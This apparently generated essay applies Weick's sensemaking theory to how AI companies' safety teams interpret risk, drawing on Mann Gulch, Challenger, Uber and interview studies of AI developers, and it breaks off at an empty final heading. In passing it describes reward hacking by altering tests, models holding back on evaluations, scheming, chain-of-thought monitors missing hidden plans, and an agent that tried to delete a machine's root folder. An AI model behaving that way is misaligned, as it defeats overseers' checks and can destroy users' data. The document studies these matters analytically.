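# How AI developers' safety teams construct a shared understanding of risk

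## What sensemaking is, and who does it in an AI company

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, employ staff to find out what harm the models could do and to prevent it. These safety teams test models before release, monitor their use, protect them from theft and help write the policies that determine when the company holds a model back. Much of the information they receive is hard to interpret at first. A model may do suspiciously well on a test, or a tester may report that a new version feels wrong but be unable to explain why. Someone has to decide whether this indicates a danger, a fault in the test or nothing important, and colleagues have to accept the answer before the company can act on it.

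Organisation scholars use the term sensemaking for the process by which people work out together what an ambiguous event means, well enough to act. The idea comes mainly from Karl Weick (1936–2026), an American social psychologist at the University of Michigan. He developed it from the late 1960s on and later applied it to disasters.

No organisation scholar appears to have published a field study from inside the safety team of a leading AI company. Outsiders rely on company reports, interviews and journalism. A company writes its incident report after the outcome is known and with its reputation at stake. People who give interviews remember selectively, and journalists hear mostly from those who are willing to talk. These sources can be good evidence of dates, who objected and what the company then did, but they are much weaker evidence of what people thought at the time, which is what sensemaking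 researchers most want to know.

### Meaning comes before decision

Weick worded his definition of sensemaking differently over the years. In *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations*, Weick (1993) described reality as something people keep producing by creating order and explaining what has already occurred. His best-known definition, from a 2005 article with Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld, is "the ongoing retrospective development of plausible images that rationalize what people are doing". Weick (2020) still cited it in *Sensemaking, Organizing, and Surpassing*. Sensemaking is "retrospective" because people can interpret only what has already happened, even if only a second ago. "Rationalize" means that the account makes their conduct look sensible to themselves and to those they answer to.

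Sensemaking is distinct from decision-making and comes first, because people can't decide until they know what they are deciding about. Weick describes decision-makers as working with clear questions and clear answers, while people making sense of something have vague questions, muddy answers and agreements they must negotiate. An organisation can therefore be good at making decisions and still fail because it has misunderstood what it is deciding about.

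Weick illustrates the difference with a case that Scott Snook studied. In April 1994 two American F-15 pilots over Iraq shot down two friendly helicopters, killing 26 people. Snook asked how the pilots came to see the helicopters as hostile, rather than why they decided to fire, and found to his discomfort that he might have made the same mistake in their place. His question widens the inquiry from the pilots' judgement to everything that shaped what they saw, including the work of people far from the cockpit.

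Sensemaking also differs from plain interpretation. Interpreters assume a meaning is already there to find. Brown, Colville and Pye (2015), in *Making Sense of Sensemaking in Organization Studies*, explain that for Weick people partly make the thing they then interpret, so sensemaking mixes discovery with invention. They call a situation "equivocal" when it is open to several meanings at once. People reduce equivocality by acting, and their action changes the situation they are trying to understand.

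### From a cue to "what happened"

Weick describes the sequence as a loop in which a flux of raw experience leads to hunches, hunches to words, and words to actions, which change the flux. He earlier called much the same process enactment, selection and retention. In *Enacted Sensemaking in Crisis Situations*, Weick (1988) illustrates the steps with a chemical plant operator who sees a gauge show an unexpected rise in temperature.

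The rise is a cue, something a person notices that makes them ask what is going on. People pick out cues based on what they already expect, and they also need to be in a position to see them. Routines, which are repeated patterns of work such as an inspection round or a launch review, determine which cues people see and who judges them.

Next the operator fits the cue to a frame, an existing category or story such as "faulty gauge" or "the tank is heating up". The operator then tests the frame by acting, and may tap the gauge, call the supervisor, walk out to the tank or carry on with a tea break. Each action creates a new situation. Walking to the tank brings information, for example, while a tea break gives the temperature time to climb. The operator now faces a problem partly of the operator's own making, which is what Weick means by "enactment".

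Finally, people keep a version of the episode as "what happened". Weick describes it as a map of if-then statements, such as "if that gauge jumps, the electricity supply is fluctuating". The map then guides what the operator notices next time, so it can become self-confirming. Weick thought this seldom happens fully, because expectations are usually weak and memories flawed.

Throughout this loop, people come to understand a crisis by acting on it, but those same actions may make it worse. Holding back is safer in the short run, but it leaves them confused.

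Weick's main case in that article was Bhopal, in India, where a leak of methyl isocyanate from a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in December 1984. He identified three influences on what the staff could see, one of which was commitment. When people have acted publicly and cannot easily reverse the action, they justify it, and the justification becomes an assumption that nobody examines. The plant's management had announced that it had corrected every safety violation listed in a 1982 report. Everyone then took safety for granted while it deteriorated. A commitment to secrecy, meant to avoid needless alarm, had a similar effect. Staff switched off the warning siren after five minutes and did not restart it until gas had been escaping for ninety minutes.

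Capacity also had an influence, because people tend to see the problems they think they can act on. The company had cut operating staff from twelve to six per shift, at a plant where workers often detected leaks by the stinging in their eyes. The last influence was expectation, which didn't require managers to hold any view about safety. Top managers regarded the plant as unimportant and spent little on it. Skilled workers lost heart and left, and the plant became as poor as the managers had assumed it was.

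Weick's analysis of Bhopal relies on other people's accounts, chiefly a book by Paul Shrivastava and newspaper reports. He grants that sensemaking may be a small cause among the many behind a crisis, and that his emphasis on human action may border on hyperbole. He defends the exaggeration as a way of finding places where people could intervene.

### Mann Gulch, 1949

The idea became famous through Weick's analysis of a forest fire in Montana that killed 13 men on 5 August 1949. He took the facts from Norman Maclean's book *Young Men and Fire* (1992).

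Fifteen smokejumpers, firefighters who parachute into remote country, landed at 4:10 in the afternoon and joined a ranger, Jim Harrison, who had been fighting the fire alone for four hours. Their radio had smashed on landing. They and the spotters on the aircraft expected what the smokejumpers called a 10:00 fire, one that a crew can surround and isolate by ten the next morning. The crew kept interpreting the fire through this frame for too long.

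The foreman, Wagner Dodge, scouted ahead with Harrison and began to worry that the thick forest near the landing place could become a death trap. He told his second in command, William Hellman, to lead the men across to the north side of the gulch and down towards the river. Then he and Harrison ate a quick meal. One of the smokejumpers, David Navon, was taking photographs. The flames across the gulch looked intense, but in Weick's account the others took the meal and the photography as signs that they were not in danger.

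Dodge rejoined the line at 5:40. He soon saw that the fire had jumped the gulch and was coming at them from 200 yards ahead. Nobody else had seen it. The rest of the crew could not understand why he turned them away from the river, where they would be safe, and sent them up a steep slope of tall grass. Flames thirty feet high followed at 610 feet a minute. Dodge shouted to the men to drop their tools. Then he lit a fire in the grass in front of them and ordered them to lie down in the patch it burned.

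No one did. Dodge lay down in the ashes and lived. Robert Sallee and Walter Rumsey got through a crevice in the ridge. The hands of Harrison's watch melted at 5:56, sixteen minutes after Dodge had returned to the head of the line.

Weick argues that the crew's roles and its understanding of the fire broke down together, each making the other worse. A smokejumper crew had a leader who sized up the situation and gave orders, and a second in command who walked at the rear, repeated the orders and made sure people understood them. When Hellman, the second in command, moved to the front, nobody did that checking, and he was more used to carrying out orders than to deciding what they should be. The line stretched out, and smoke and noise kept the men from comparing what they saw. The order to drop their tools took away what made them firefighters, and by the time Dodge gave the one order that would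 have saved them, they no longer heard it as an order from a foreman to his crew. Weick uses the term "cosmology episode" for a moment when people stop understanding what is happening and, at the same time, lose the means of recovering that understanding.

Weick finds support in how the survivors behaved. Sallee and Rumsey stayed together, and Dodge kept thinking of the others as a group he was responsible for. Following Freud, Weick infers that a group falls apart before it panics.

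The account of the fire's physical course is fairly reliable, because Maclean worked with two mathematicians who modeled the fire's spread backwards from the evidence. The evidence for the rest is weaker. Maclean started collecting documents in 1976, when Dodge had been dead for more than twenty years. Sallee and Rumsey went back to the gulch with him, and physical traces showed that they remembered the minutes before their escape less accurately than the time after it. A member of the Forest Service inquiry had also persuaded them, in 1951, to change their testimony about the timing of key events. We can only infer what kind of fire the dead men thought they faced, and whether losing their tools shook their sense of who they were. A simpler account, in which frightened men could hardly hear Dodge and ran from the heat, would fit most of the same facts.

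The case has nonetheless shaped decades of research. Parrish, Clark and Holloway (2020) started from it in *The collapse of sensemaking at Yarnell Hill*, their study of an Arizona fire that killed 19 firefighters in 2013. Weick himself proposed four things that might keep a group from breaking down in this way. Its members should be able to improvise, keep everyone's roles in mind so they can fill in for one another, be somewhat suspicious of their own knowledge, and treat each other's reports with respect. Wildland firefighters later adopted a protocol that partly reflects the third of these. As Weick describes it, they post lookouts and stay in communication to deal with the fire they think they understand, and mark escape routes and safety zones in case they are wrong.

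### Seven properties, and why a plausible answer ends the search

Weick set out the theory at length in *Sensemaking in Organizations* (1995), which lists seven properties of sensemaking. The examples below are invented and set in an AI company.

1. It is grounded in identity. A security engineer who sees a model reach a server it should not reach thinks of a break-in, while an alignment researcher thinks of a model with the wrong goals.
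2. It is retrospective. A team calls some odd outputs "the first signs" only once it knows what followed.
3. It is enactive, meaning that people help to create what they then have to explain. An evaluator who asks a model whether it is plotting gets text about plotting.
4. It is social. An engineer who is unsure about an alert looks to see whether the colleague at the next desk seems worried.
5. It is ongoing. When the launch review opens, half the people in the room have already formed a view over weeks of chat messages.
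6. It works through extracted cues. One sentence from a long transcript becomes all that anyone remembers of a test.
7. It is driven by plausibility rather than accuracy. "The grading script had a bug" accounts for a strange score, and everyone goes back to work.

Safety staff will find the last property the most uncomfortable, since accuracy is supposed to be their job. Weick argued that people under pressure need an account that is coherent, fits what they have seen and lets them act. Accuracy usually comes too late to help, if it comes at all. *Plausibility over Accuracy* (2013), a consultant's blog post, quotes him as saying, "Even if accuracy were important, executives seldom produce it." He was fond of a story, taken from a poem by Miroslav Holub, about soldiers lost in the Alps who find their way out with a map that turns out to show the Pyrenees. The map calmed them and got them moving.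 The story illustrates his point well, but a poem is not evidence, and a wrong map may also lead soldiers into danger.

So people tend to stop looking for an explanation once they find one that lets them act, whether or not it is true. The 10:00 fire was plausible. How much damage this does depends on how strict people are about what counts as plausible, and on whether they reconsider when new cues arrive. When Weick wrote about Bhopal again in 2010, he similarly faulted the staff there for having a low standard of plausibility, hardly doubting their first ideas and seldom updating them.

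People also prefer explanations that resemble something they know. Weick links this preference to what the sociologist Diane Vaughan calls the normalisation of deviance, in which a group comes to accept a repeated anomaly as normal because no harm has followed. High-reliability organisations, which run dangerous operations with few accidents, deliberately counter it by keeping their attention on failure.

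### What scholars dispute

Brown and colleagues report that scholars have not agreed on a definition of sensemaking, and two of the disagreements they list affect how anyone would study a safety team. Some scholars place sensemaking in the mental maps a person brings to an event. Others place it in the exchanges between people, or more narrowly in the language they use. Mann Gulch can support either view. Each man expected a 10:00 fire, but the men also relied on one another to judge the danger, and they became disoriented when they could no longer do so. In a company, better training or more varied hiring should help if the problem is in individuals' mental maps, but if it is in the exchanges between people, it matters more who attends the review and whether a junior tester can interrupt it.

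The other disagreement is over when sensemaking happens. Some scholars think it goes on all the time, even in dull meetings, while others think a surprise or a crisis sets it off. Weick, drawing on work by Jörgen Sandberg and Haridimos Tsoukas, suggests a way to combine the two views: people cope with their work without much reflection until something interrupts them, then start to deliberate, and their thinking becomes more abstract if the interruption persists. In *Making sense of the sensemaking perspective* (2014), Sandberg and Tsoukas found that researchers had mostly studied distinct episodes set off by ambiguous events. That bias is hard to avoid when studying AI companies, because they publish accounts of incidents but almost never of routine work. If sensemaking is constant, many of the judgements that matter are made during that routine work.

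Schildt and co-authors make a related complaint, that the effects of power on sensemaking remain poorly understood. The closest concept is sensegiving, which covers attempts by leaders or others to shape how colleagues interpret events. Examples include an executive opening a meeting with "we think this is a measurement problem" and a researcher circulating an alarming transcript. A typology by Sally Maitlis, summarised in TheorizeIt's *Theory of Organizational Sensemaking*, sorts organisations by how much sensegiving leaders and other interested parties do. She calls the result fragmented when leaders do little and the others do a great deal, and minimal when neither group does much.

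### Who interprets risk in an AI company

Companies differ and reorganise often, but the same kinds of people recur.

| Who | What usually reaches them | What they tend to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators, inside the company or at outside testing bodies | Test scores and transcripts | Is the result real, or did the test go wrong? |
| Alignment researchers | Odd behaviour in training or testing | Is the model pursuing something its developers did not intend? |
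| Security staff | Access logs and intrusion alerts | Has anyone, or any system, gone where it should not? |
| On-call responders, engineers who take turns answering alerts | An alarm, at any hour | How severe is it, and whom should I wake? |
| Internal advisory groups | Written reports from the teams above | Does the evidence meet the company's own standard? |
| Executives | A recommendation, along with a launch date | Release, restrict or wait? |
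| Board committees | Briefings from management | Did the company follow its policy? |

At OpenAI, the main internal body is the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the evidence on a model and makes recommendations to the company's leaders; the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them. At Anthropic, an executive with the title of Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for carrying out the company's safety policy. Passing a concern to people with the authority to stop or change the work is called escalation. The material usually gets shorter as it is escalated. An executive may see one paragraph about two hundred transcripts that an evaluator has read. Other staff have therefore done most of the fitting of cues to frames before anyone with the authority to stop a launch looks at the matter.

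One source of cues is the evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can find and exploit a flaw in software. The results are often equivocal in Brown and colleagues' sense. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, that the testers did not draw it out, or that the model held back. A high score may reflect skill or training data that included the questions.

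Reward hacking is also hard to interpret. A model hacks its reward when it earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend, for instance by altering the tests that check its program instead of fixing the program. Staff can classify this as a "training bug" or as "the model cheats when it can", and the two labels lead to quite different amounts of work. To investigate further, staff can use chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or another AI system read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. This can reveal a plan to cheat, but the written reasoning may not reflect everything that drives the answer, so a transcript that shows no such plan does not prove that the model had none.

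People share these judgements through three kinds of document. The first is the internal report of evaluation results, which includes scores, sample transcripts and the testers' caveats. When someone summarises the report, they are most likely to leave out the caveats.

Safety frameworks are published policies in which a company states which dangers it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. They centre on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards, such as being able to give real help to someone building a biological weapon. In Weick's vocabulary, a threshold is a frame that the company agrees on before the cue arrives. This leaves less to argue about under pressure, but only for the dangers its drafters thought of. When tests cannot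 settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, the company may act as if it has, which is known as precautionary classification. A framework is also a public commitment, so it could have the effect Weick described at Bhopal, where managers who had announced that a problem was solved stopped looking for it.

System cards are the reports that companies publish when they release a model. They describe the tests the company ran, the results and its reasons for judging the release acceptable. They are the last step of the loop, the version that people keep as "what happened". Because staff write them after the company has decided to release, they show the interpretation that prevailed. Some cards also report doubtful results or the objections of outside testers, but the company chooses what to include.

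## How safety staff read warning signs: field studies

Organisation scholars have spent long periods with people who watch for danger in aviation, nuclear power and the navy. They have also reconstructed, year by year, how NASA's engineers judged a fault that later destroyed a spacecraft. Research on the people who build AI is newer and relies mostly on interviews. It has not yet covered the safety teams of frontier companies, the few firms that train the most capable models.

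### NASA and the O-rings

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the two solid-fuel booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings were supposed to seal each joint, the second as a backup to the first, but they failed to seal this one in the cold that morning. A contractor, Morton Thiokol, built the boosters in Utah, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the work.

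*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the American sociologist Diane Vaughan, is the most influential account of the decision to launch. Vaughan reconstructed what the engineers thought from NASA's records, transcripts of interviews by government investigators and her own interviews, because she had not watched them at work. She called this method historical ethnography. She concluded that the decision had developed over years.

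The designers had assumed that hot gas would never reach the rings that sealed the booster joints. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, engineers took the boosters apart and found that gas had eroded one of the rings by 0.053 inches. They looked for a cause in the putty that shielded the ring, and they tested how much damage a ring could take. A ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed at about three times the pressure of a real flight. This gave the engineers a safety margin for judging later damage. When erosion returned early in 1984, it fell within that margin, and reviewers recommended flying the next mission, accepting that some erosion might occur.

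Vaughan found the same sequence several times. Engineers noticed a sign of danger, and NASA formally acknowledged the increased risk. The engineers then reviewed the evidence, NASA formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. Its safe return counted as evidence for the analysis. She named this pattern the normalisation of deviance. Deviance here means departing from what the design originally allowed, which can happen without anyone breaking a rule. At NASA, each step went through the proper review with data to support it.

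The damage grew worse in 1985. After a January launch, the coldest up to then, engineers found soot that had blown past a primary ring. On a flight that April, gas burned through a primary ring and damaged the backup. In response, Marshall placed a formal constraint on launches in July, but its booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, waived it before every later flight.

These flights form a clear trend in hindsight, but Vaughan argues that the signals at the time were mixed, weak or routine. They were mixed because a flight with damage was often followed by flights without any. The evidence about temperature was weak because it rested largely on one launch in record Florida cold, which the engineers did not expect to see again. By late 1985 erosion was so common that finding it had become routine.

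### What got lost between units

Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organisation's division into specialised units keeps information from people, even when nobody is hiding anything. Before each flight, findings about the boosters went up through four levels of review. At each higher level, presenters had less time and more parts of the shuttle to cover, so they cut material. Senior officials mostly heard that the booster joint was an acceptable risk, with little of the reasoning or doubt behind that judgement. They could have asked for the full documents, but there were far too many to read.

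Having to discuss the risk by telephone made things worse on the evening before the launch. A freezing night was forecast, and Thiokol's engineers advised NASA not to launch below 53 degrees Fahrenheit. Managers from Marshall, some in Alabama and some at the launch site in Florida, attacked the argument. They pointed out that the data were inconsistent, because soot had also got past a ring on a warm day. Thiokol asked for a few minutes off the line, during which a senior manager told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the company's executives reversed the recommendation. When the call resumed, a manager from Marshall asked whether anyone disagreed. Nobody in Utah spoke up, and the people at the other sites couldn't see the engineers' faces. Marshall's managers considered the question settled at their level and did not mention it to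 the senior officials who gave the final approval.

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) use *Challenger* as their standard example of an organisation that fails to put together what its parts know. Some people among NASA's many teams and contractors understood the danger. Kroll and colleagues think AI developers run a similar risk when they test a model as a single component and take a good score as proof that the whole system, including the people around it, is safe.

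### Did the managers gamble?

In Vaughan's account, schedule pressure mattered as something everyone had learnt to live with, and it shaped what they saw as reasonable. A popular explanation of the disaster was that managers knowingly risked seven lives to keep to a launch schedule. Vaughan at first suspected much the same and expected to find managers breaking safety rules to save time, but she dropped the idea once she learnt how the rules worked. NASA's procedures allowed managers to waive a constraint, for instance, and Mulloy had done so on the record. NASA had also postponed other launches over technical faults. Another important piece of evidence was that the engineers, who had little to gain from a gamble, had also classed the joint as an acceptable risk until that last evening.

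Critics of Diane Vaughan's account of the Challenger disaster, in which NASA and its contractor Thiokol came to accept damage to the rocket's seals as normal, think it excuses the managers. Charles Perrow, the sociologist who wrote *Normal Accidents*, objected that she had attributed to culture what was really an exercise of power. The engineers advised against launching, NASA showed its displeasure, and Thiokol executives overruled the engineers. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the disaster, compared NASA's reliance on past successes to Russian roulette. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior man at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation to launch and later wrote a memoir that holds particular managers responsible. Roger Boisjoly, a specialist on the seals, had warned his superiors in July 1985 that a failure could kill people, so at least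 one engineer did not regard the damage as normal.

Vaughan answers that Boisjoly's memo was a plea for more people to work on a repair, and that when Thiokol briefed NASA headquarters that August, it still advised that the shuttle could safely keep flying in the meantime. Her account explains well why years of damage never led to a halt. It is less helpful in explaining the evening before the launch, when the engineers found that they had to prove the launch unsafe instead of having to prove it safe, as was usual. Much of the evidence about that evening is also testimony that people gave after seven deaths, when managers had reason to describe an honest mistake and engineers had reason to describe an ignored warning.

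When an AI company's records show a series of reviews that each found an anomaly acceptable, the reviews may reflect careful engineering or a slowly loosening standard. To tell which, a reader needs to know what the company said it would accept before the anomaly appeared.

### Airline investigators who look for doubt

In *Interrogating the unknown*, Carl Macrae (2007) reported an ethnography of flight safety investigators at airlines. He spent time among them as they worked and tried to understand the work as they do. The investigators have to catch dangers early by judging which weak signals point to one. Most of these signals are reports of minor events that harmed nobody.

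Macrae found that airline investigators identified risks largely by looking for what the airline did not know. They picked up on small moments of doubt, where something the organisation believed looked questionable, and deliberately made the doubt bigger. In a hypothetical case, a crew sets the wing flaps wrongly before take-off and corrects the mistake within seconds. Someone could record this as "crew error, corrected" and close the file. An investigator of the kind Macrae describes would ask whether the airline knows how often this happens, whether a new checklist contributed, and what would have caught the mistake if the crew had not. If nobody can answer, the investigator has identified a risk.

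Macrae attributes the habit to a shared culture of analysis as much as to individual temperament. The investigators assumed that an organisation's knowledge is limited, partial and fallible. Weick observed that people stop searching once they have a plausible account, but these investigators made a practice of resuming the search. NASA's engineers, by comparison, asked how much erosion a ring could tolerate, when they might have asked what else they had misunderstood about a joint that had already done something its designers thought impossible.

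The study describes how investigators come to recognise something as a risk, but it cannot show whether airlines with more sceptical investigators have fewer accidents. Airlines also fly similar routes in similar aircraft many times a day, so an investigator with a doubt can search earlier reports for a pattern, while someone evaluating a new AI model may have only a few weeks of transcripts to search.

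### High-reliability organisations

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, set out to learn why some organisations run dangerous technology with so few accidents. They and their colleagues did fieldwork on American aircraft carriers, in air traffic control and at a nuclear power station. Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later condensed this research into five principles in their book *Managing the Unexpected*.

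- **Preoccupation with failure.** Staff treat a small error or a near miss as a sign that something may be wrong elsewhere.
- **Reluctance to simplify.** They are slow to file an odd event under a familiar heading, and they want people with different backgrounds to look at it.
- **Sensitivity to operations.** Managers keep track of what front-line staff are dealing with now, which may differ from the plan.
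- **Commitment to resilience.** They assume that some errors will get through, and they practise containing them.
- **Deference to expertise.** When something goes wrong, the decision moves to whoever knows most about it, whatever that person's rank.

A popular story in this literature is about a seaman on an aircraft carrier who reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could suck it in. His commander sent the planes already in the air to bases on land while the crew searched for it. The next day, the commander praised him at a ceremony on the deck. A fair test of the same principles at an AI company is whether a junior tester could hold up a release by admitting a mistake and be thanked for it.

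Writers on AI have begun to borrow these ideas. *Sensible AI* (2022) applied them to designing tools that explain a model's output to its users. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends that organisations deploying AI make near misses easy to report, protect the people who escalate them, and have set routines for turning reports into new evaluations.

There is a serious objection to applying all of these findings to AI companies. Karen Marais, Nicolas Dulac and Nancy Leveson, engineers at MIT, argued in 2004 that the organisations in the original research had unusually stable work. Navies have landed aircraft on ships for generations, and air traffic controllers adopt new equipment slowly, so their staff know what a normal day looks like and can tell when something is wrong. An AI company may replace its best model within months, and the new one may do things that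 no earlier model could. Scott Sagan, a political scientist, had also suggested in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that an organisation with a clean record may just have been lucky. He found a string of near accidents in the American nuclear forces, which had looked extremely reliable from outside.

The objection applies more strongly to some principles, such as sensitivity to operations, which depends on long experience of what is normal. Reluctance to simplify does not require that experience, and it is arguably more useful where the technology changes quickly, because familiar categories are then more likely to be wrong.

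In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, analysed 48 public reports and documents about the crash. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept switching its label for her between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". With each switch it lost the record of her movement that it needed to predict her path. When it finally registered an emergency, it held back any braking for one second, a delay Uber's engineers had built in to avoid hard stops over false alarms.

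Uber's organisation had comparable gaps. It had no safety plan or dedicated safety manager for its road tests. It had cut the number of people in each car from two to one and disbanded a team of specialist test drivers. Staff who saw a safety problem could not halt the testing. The software's delay and the company's rules made it hard to act on an early, uncertain sign of danger. Macrae relied here on reports by investigators and journalists, who were looking for causes after a death, so we learn less from this analysis than from his airline research about what staff noticed on an ordinary day.

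### What IBM's developers notice, and what they act on

*The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent study of people who build AI products. It draws on interviews with 35 IBM developers who build agents, which are AI systems that use tools and take many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. All 35 had some experience of dealing with the risks of such products.

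Each developer first filled in a questionnaire about the product and its risks. In an interview of about an hour, the developer ranked five of the relevant risks, which the researchers had picked at random, and explained the order. The developer then drew a diagram of one risk the team had tried to reduce, showing its causes, its possible consequences and the safeguards against each. The researchers organised the answers by what made developers aware of a risk, motivated them to address it and enabled them to do so. The numbers below are how many of the 35 developers raised each point.

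| | What helped | What got in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Seeing what an agent can do wrong: inaccuracy that builds up over many steps (19), actions that nobody can trace or explain (16), leaks of company or personal data (14) | No established guidance or expertise (9); hype that obscured what agents can really do (8) |
| Motivation | A threat to the quality of the agent's work (14), to users' willingness to adopt it (13), to live operation (12) or to legal compliance (11) | Engineering cost (22); risks that seemed to belong to someone else (15); loss of performance (12); other business priorities (10); lack of time (9) |
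| Ability | Checks on the agent's output (14); ordinary software practices such as backups, monitoring and code review (14) | Controls that are themselves unpredictable (17) or immature (13); no good way to assess the risk (10) |

Developers paid more attention to dangers close to the product than to more distant harms. One developer's agent had tried to find and delete the root folder, which contains everything else on a machine, and the developer learnt of this from IBM's cybersecurity team. The developers did not treat job losses or privacy as central concerns, although a survey of about 10,000 people in ten countries had found both among the public's main worries about AI. Lee and colleagues think there were few occasions to raise such harms because the company's ways of identifying risk revolved around the product. They do not conclude that the developers were unaware of them.

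Divided responsibility caused problems like those in Vaughan's work. One developer, who said "I'm the tech guy", promised only to make the agent's results as reproducible as possible and considered any remaining failures the organisation's responsibility. The same developer said regulation was "not really my concern". Another team knew that a tool its agent depended on had a security flaw, but the team could not fix it, and the tool's maintainers did not treat it as a priority.

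The developers also differed in how they treated what they didn't understand. One worried less about agents calling nonexistent functions because the larger models "don't hallucinate anymore". This is similar to how NASA came to trust the O-rings, relying on recent good performance instead of understanding the fault. Another developer ranked leaks of confidential data high because nobody fully understood how to prevent them, which is closer to the attitude of Macrae's investigators.

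Many of the available safeguards use a second AI model to check the first, and that model can fail in the same unpredictable way. Many others make the agent less useful by limiting what it can do. One developer had added a disclaimer about what the agent might do wrong, and called it "a crappy solution".

Developers reported these findings in interviews, and the researchers did not watch them at work. The sample comes from a single company and probably leans towards people who care about risk. The three researchers who analysed the transcripts worked for IBM, though they developed their categories with colleagues outside the company. The developers build products on top of AI models, and may face different pressures from a safety team that decides whether a new model is fit for release.

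### Other practitioners

A smaller set of conversations shows how information can fail to pass between engineers. The researchers talked for a total of about five hours with three employees of a medical device maker, a cybersecurity expert who works on vehicles, and a policy expert who had worked for Britain's medical devices regulator. They used no fixed questions because they wanted to hear how risk comes up in everyday work and suspected that official frameworks miss much of it. The cybersecurity expert described a braking system with around twenty sensors, all of which used machine learning, but the safety engineers who had to sign off on the brakes insisted that the vehicle contained none.

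The former regulator described a different gap, in the rules for classifying medical devices by risk. Those rules barely covered automation, so the maker of a new AI device might have nothing to compare it with and would have to propose its own standard of accuracy. The researchers spoke with five people, all partners in the same research project, so their findings cannot show how common these problems are. Many other partners declined to speak on the record, and the device maker required a confidentiality agreement and approved what the researchers could use.

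Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, studied people who build software on models that others have trained. They interviewed 18 developers, surveyed 86 more and compared the answers with 874 recorded AI incidents. The developers knew a good deal about safety problems but often did too little early on, when preparing a project and choosing a model. Like IBM's developers, they lacked concrete guidance, and some were much more thorough than others.

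*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) studies red teamers, who attack a model with hostile or tricky requests to find out how it fails. They are the closest group to a safety team in this literature. The researchers interviewed 17 people in China who do or manage this work, some at technology companies and others at universities, specialist firms or on government projects. They found that organisational resistance and inertia weakened the testing, and that some harms to vulnerable users came to light only after release. More than half of the interviewees had less than a year's experience, and the researchers recruited many of them through personal contacts. The researchers also review earlier studies in which employees took a personal risk by raising ethical concerns, and reorganisations broke up the relationships and memory that a team relied on. Both would make it harder for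 staff to recognise an anomaly that colleagues had seen a year before.

### Do AI safety researchers think too much alike?

Safety staff also bring assumptions from the wider field of AI safety. FAR AI, a research non-profit, published *Big Picture AI Safety*, an account of 17 interviews held with experts between March 2023 and February 2024. A few of the experts, including Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, worked at frontier companies. The interviewer asked how AI might cause a catastrophe, what could prevent one, and what mistakes the AI safety movement had made.

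Eight of the 17 said the field was too insular. Some wanted more contact with universities or researchers who study AI's present harms, and others said colleagues trained in mathematics and computing undervalued the social sciences. Four thought too many people adopted the views of a few leaders. Three worried the field was too close to the leading companies, where researchers may want their employer to win and may be unable to speak freely even after they leave.

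*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published in *Transformer*, argues that AI safety researchers can mistake agreement for evidence because their community is so close-knit. Many share funders, training programmes, offices and friends, mostly in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. They often publish on their own forums, where outsiders seldom review the work. The article quotes a paper on "scheming" (the possibility that a model secretly pursues its own goals) that warns that researchers who already fear rogue AI may read too much into ambiguous behaviour. *Transformer* discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds much of the field.

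If the argument is right, someone who has spent years reading about scheming will suspect it when a model appears to hide something in a transcript, while someone who has not will suspect a confused model or a badly written test. A safety team might also miss harms that the field rarely discusses. Kroll and colleagues complain that such harms are overlooked, and they reject the whole idea of risk "from AI" as a distraction from how accidents happen in real organisations. They draw on an ethnography by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024), who studied the AI safety community through its forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises that study as finding close networks and a shared jargon that gave a small group influence and might also narrow its thinking.

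*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts, some of whom knew the safety term "instrumental convergence", the idea that very different goals would lead an AI to seek power and self-preservation. Those who knew the term were less likely to expect future AI to remain a tool without goals of its own (29%, against 41% of those who didn't). They were also less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risk, though the correlation was weak (−0.23). Contact with the safety community may have taught them its conclusions, or people who were already worried may have read more.

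Defenders can point to the disagreement in the interviews, which was greater than the interviewer had expected. Seven respondents broadly accepted the standard story of a misaligned AI that takes over, two explicitly rejected it, and others stressed misuse, inequality or the decay of institutions. Respondents also disagreed about whether the field relied too heavily on theory. People who argue this much about their premises and criticise their own field this freely still seem to be thinking critically. *Transformer* concedes that closeness also has practical advantages. People who know each other can exchange results within days, while even a fast academic conference takes about three months, and peer review in machine learning has serious problems of its own.

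The reply is only partly convincing. The interviewer chose respondents partly for their diversity of opinion, but everyone who took part, including FAR AI's founder, Adam Gleave, already gave some weight to the idea that AI could threaten human existence. People who disagree about how a catastrophe would happen can still all be more inclined than an outsider to see a strange output as a sign of one.

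Commercial interests may push the other way inside a company. A former OpenAI researcher told *Transformer* that the company set "a much, much lower bar" for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its downsides. Another former employee said that policy, communications and legal staff combed through research papers for anything unflattering, and that this affected which projects people took on. A safety researcher in that position may readily suspect danger but hesitate to write about it. In that case, readers of the company's publications would underestimate how worried its staff were.

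### The missing study

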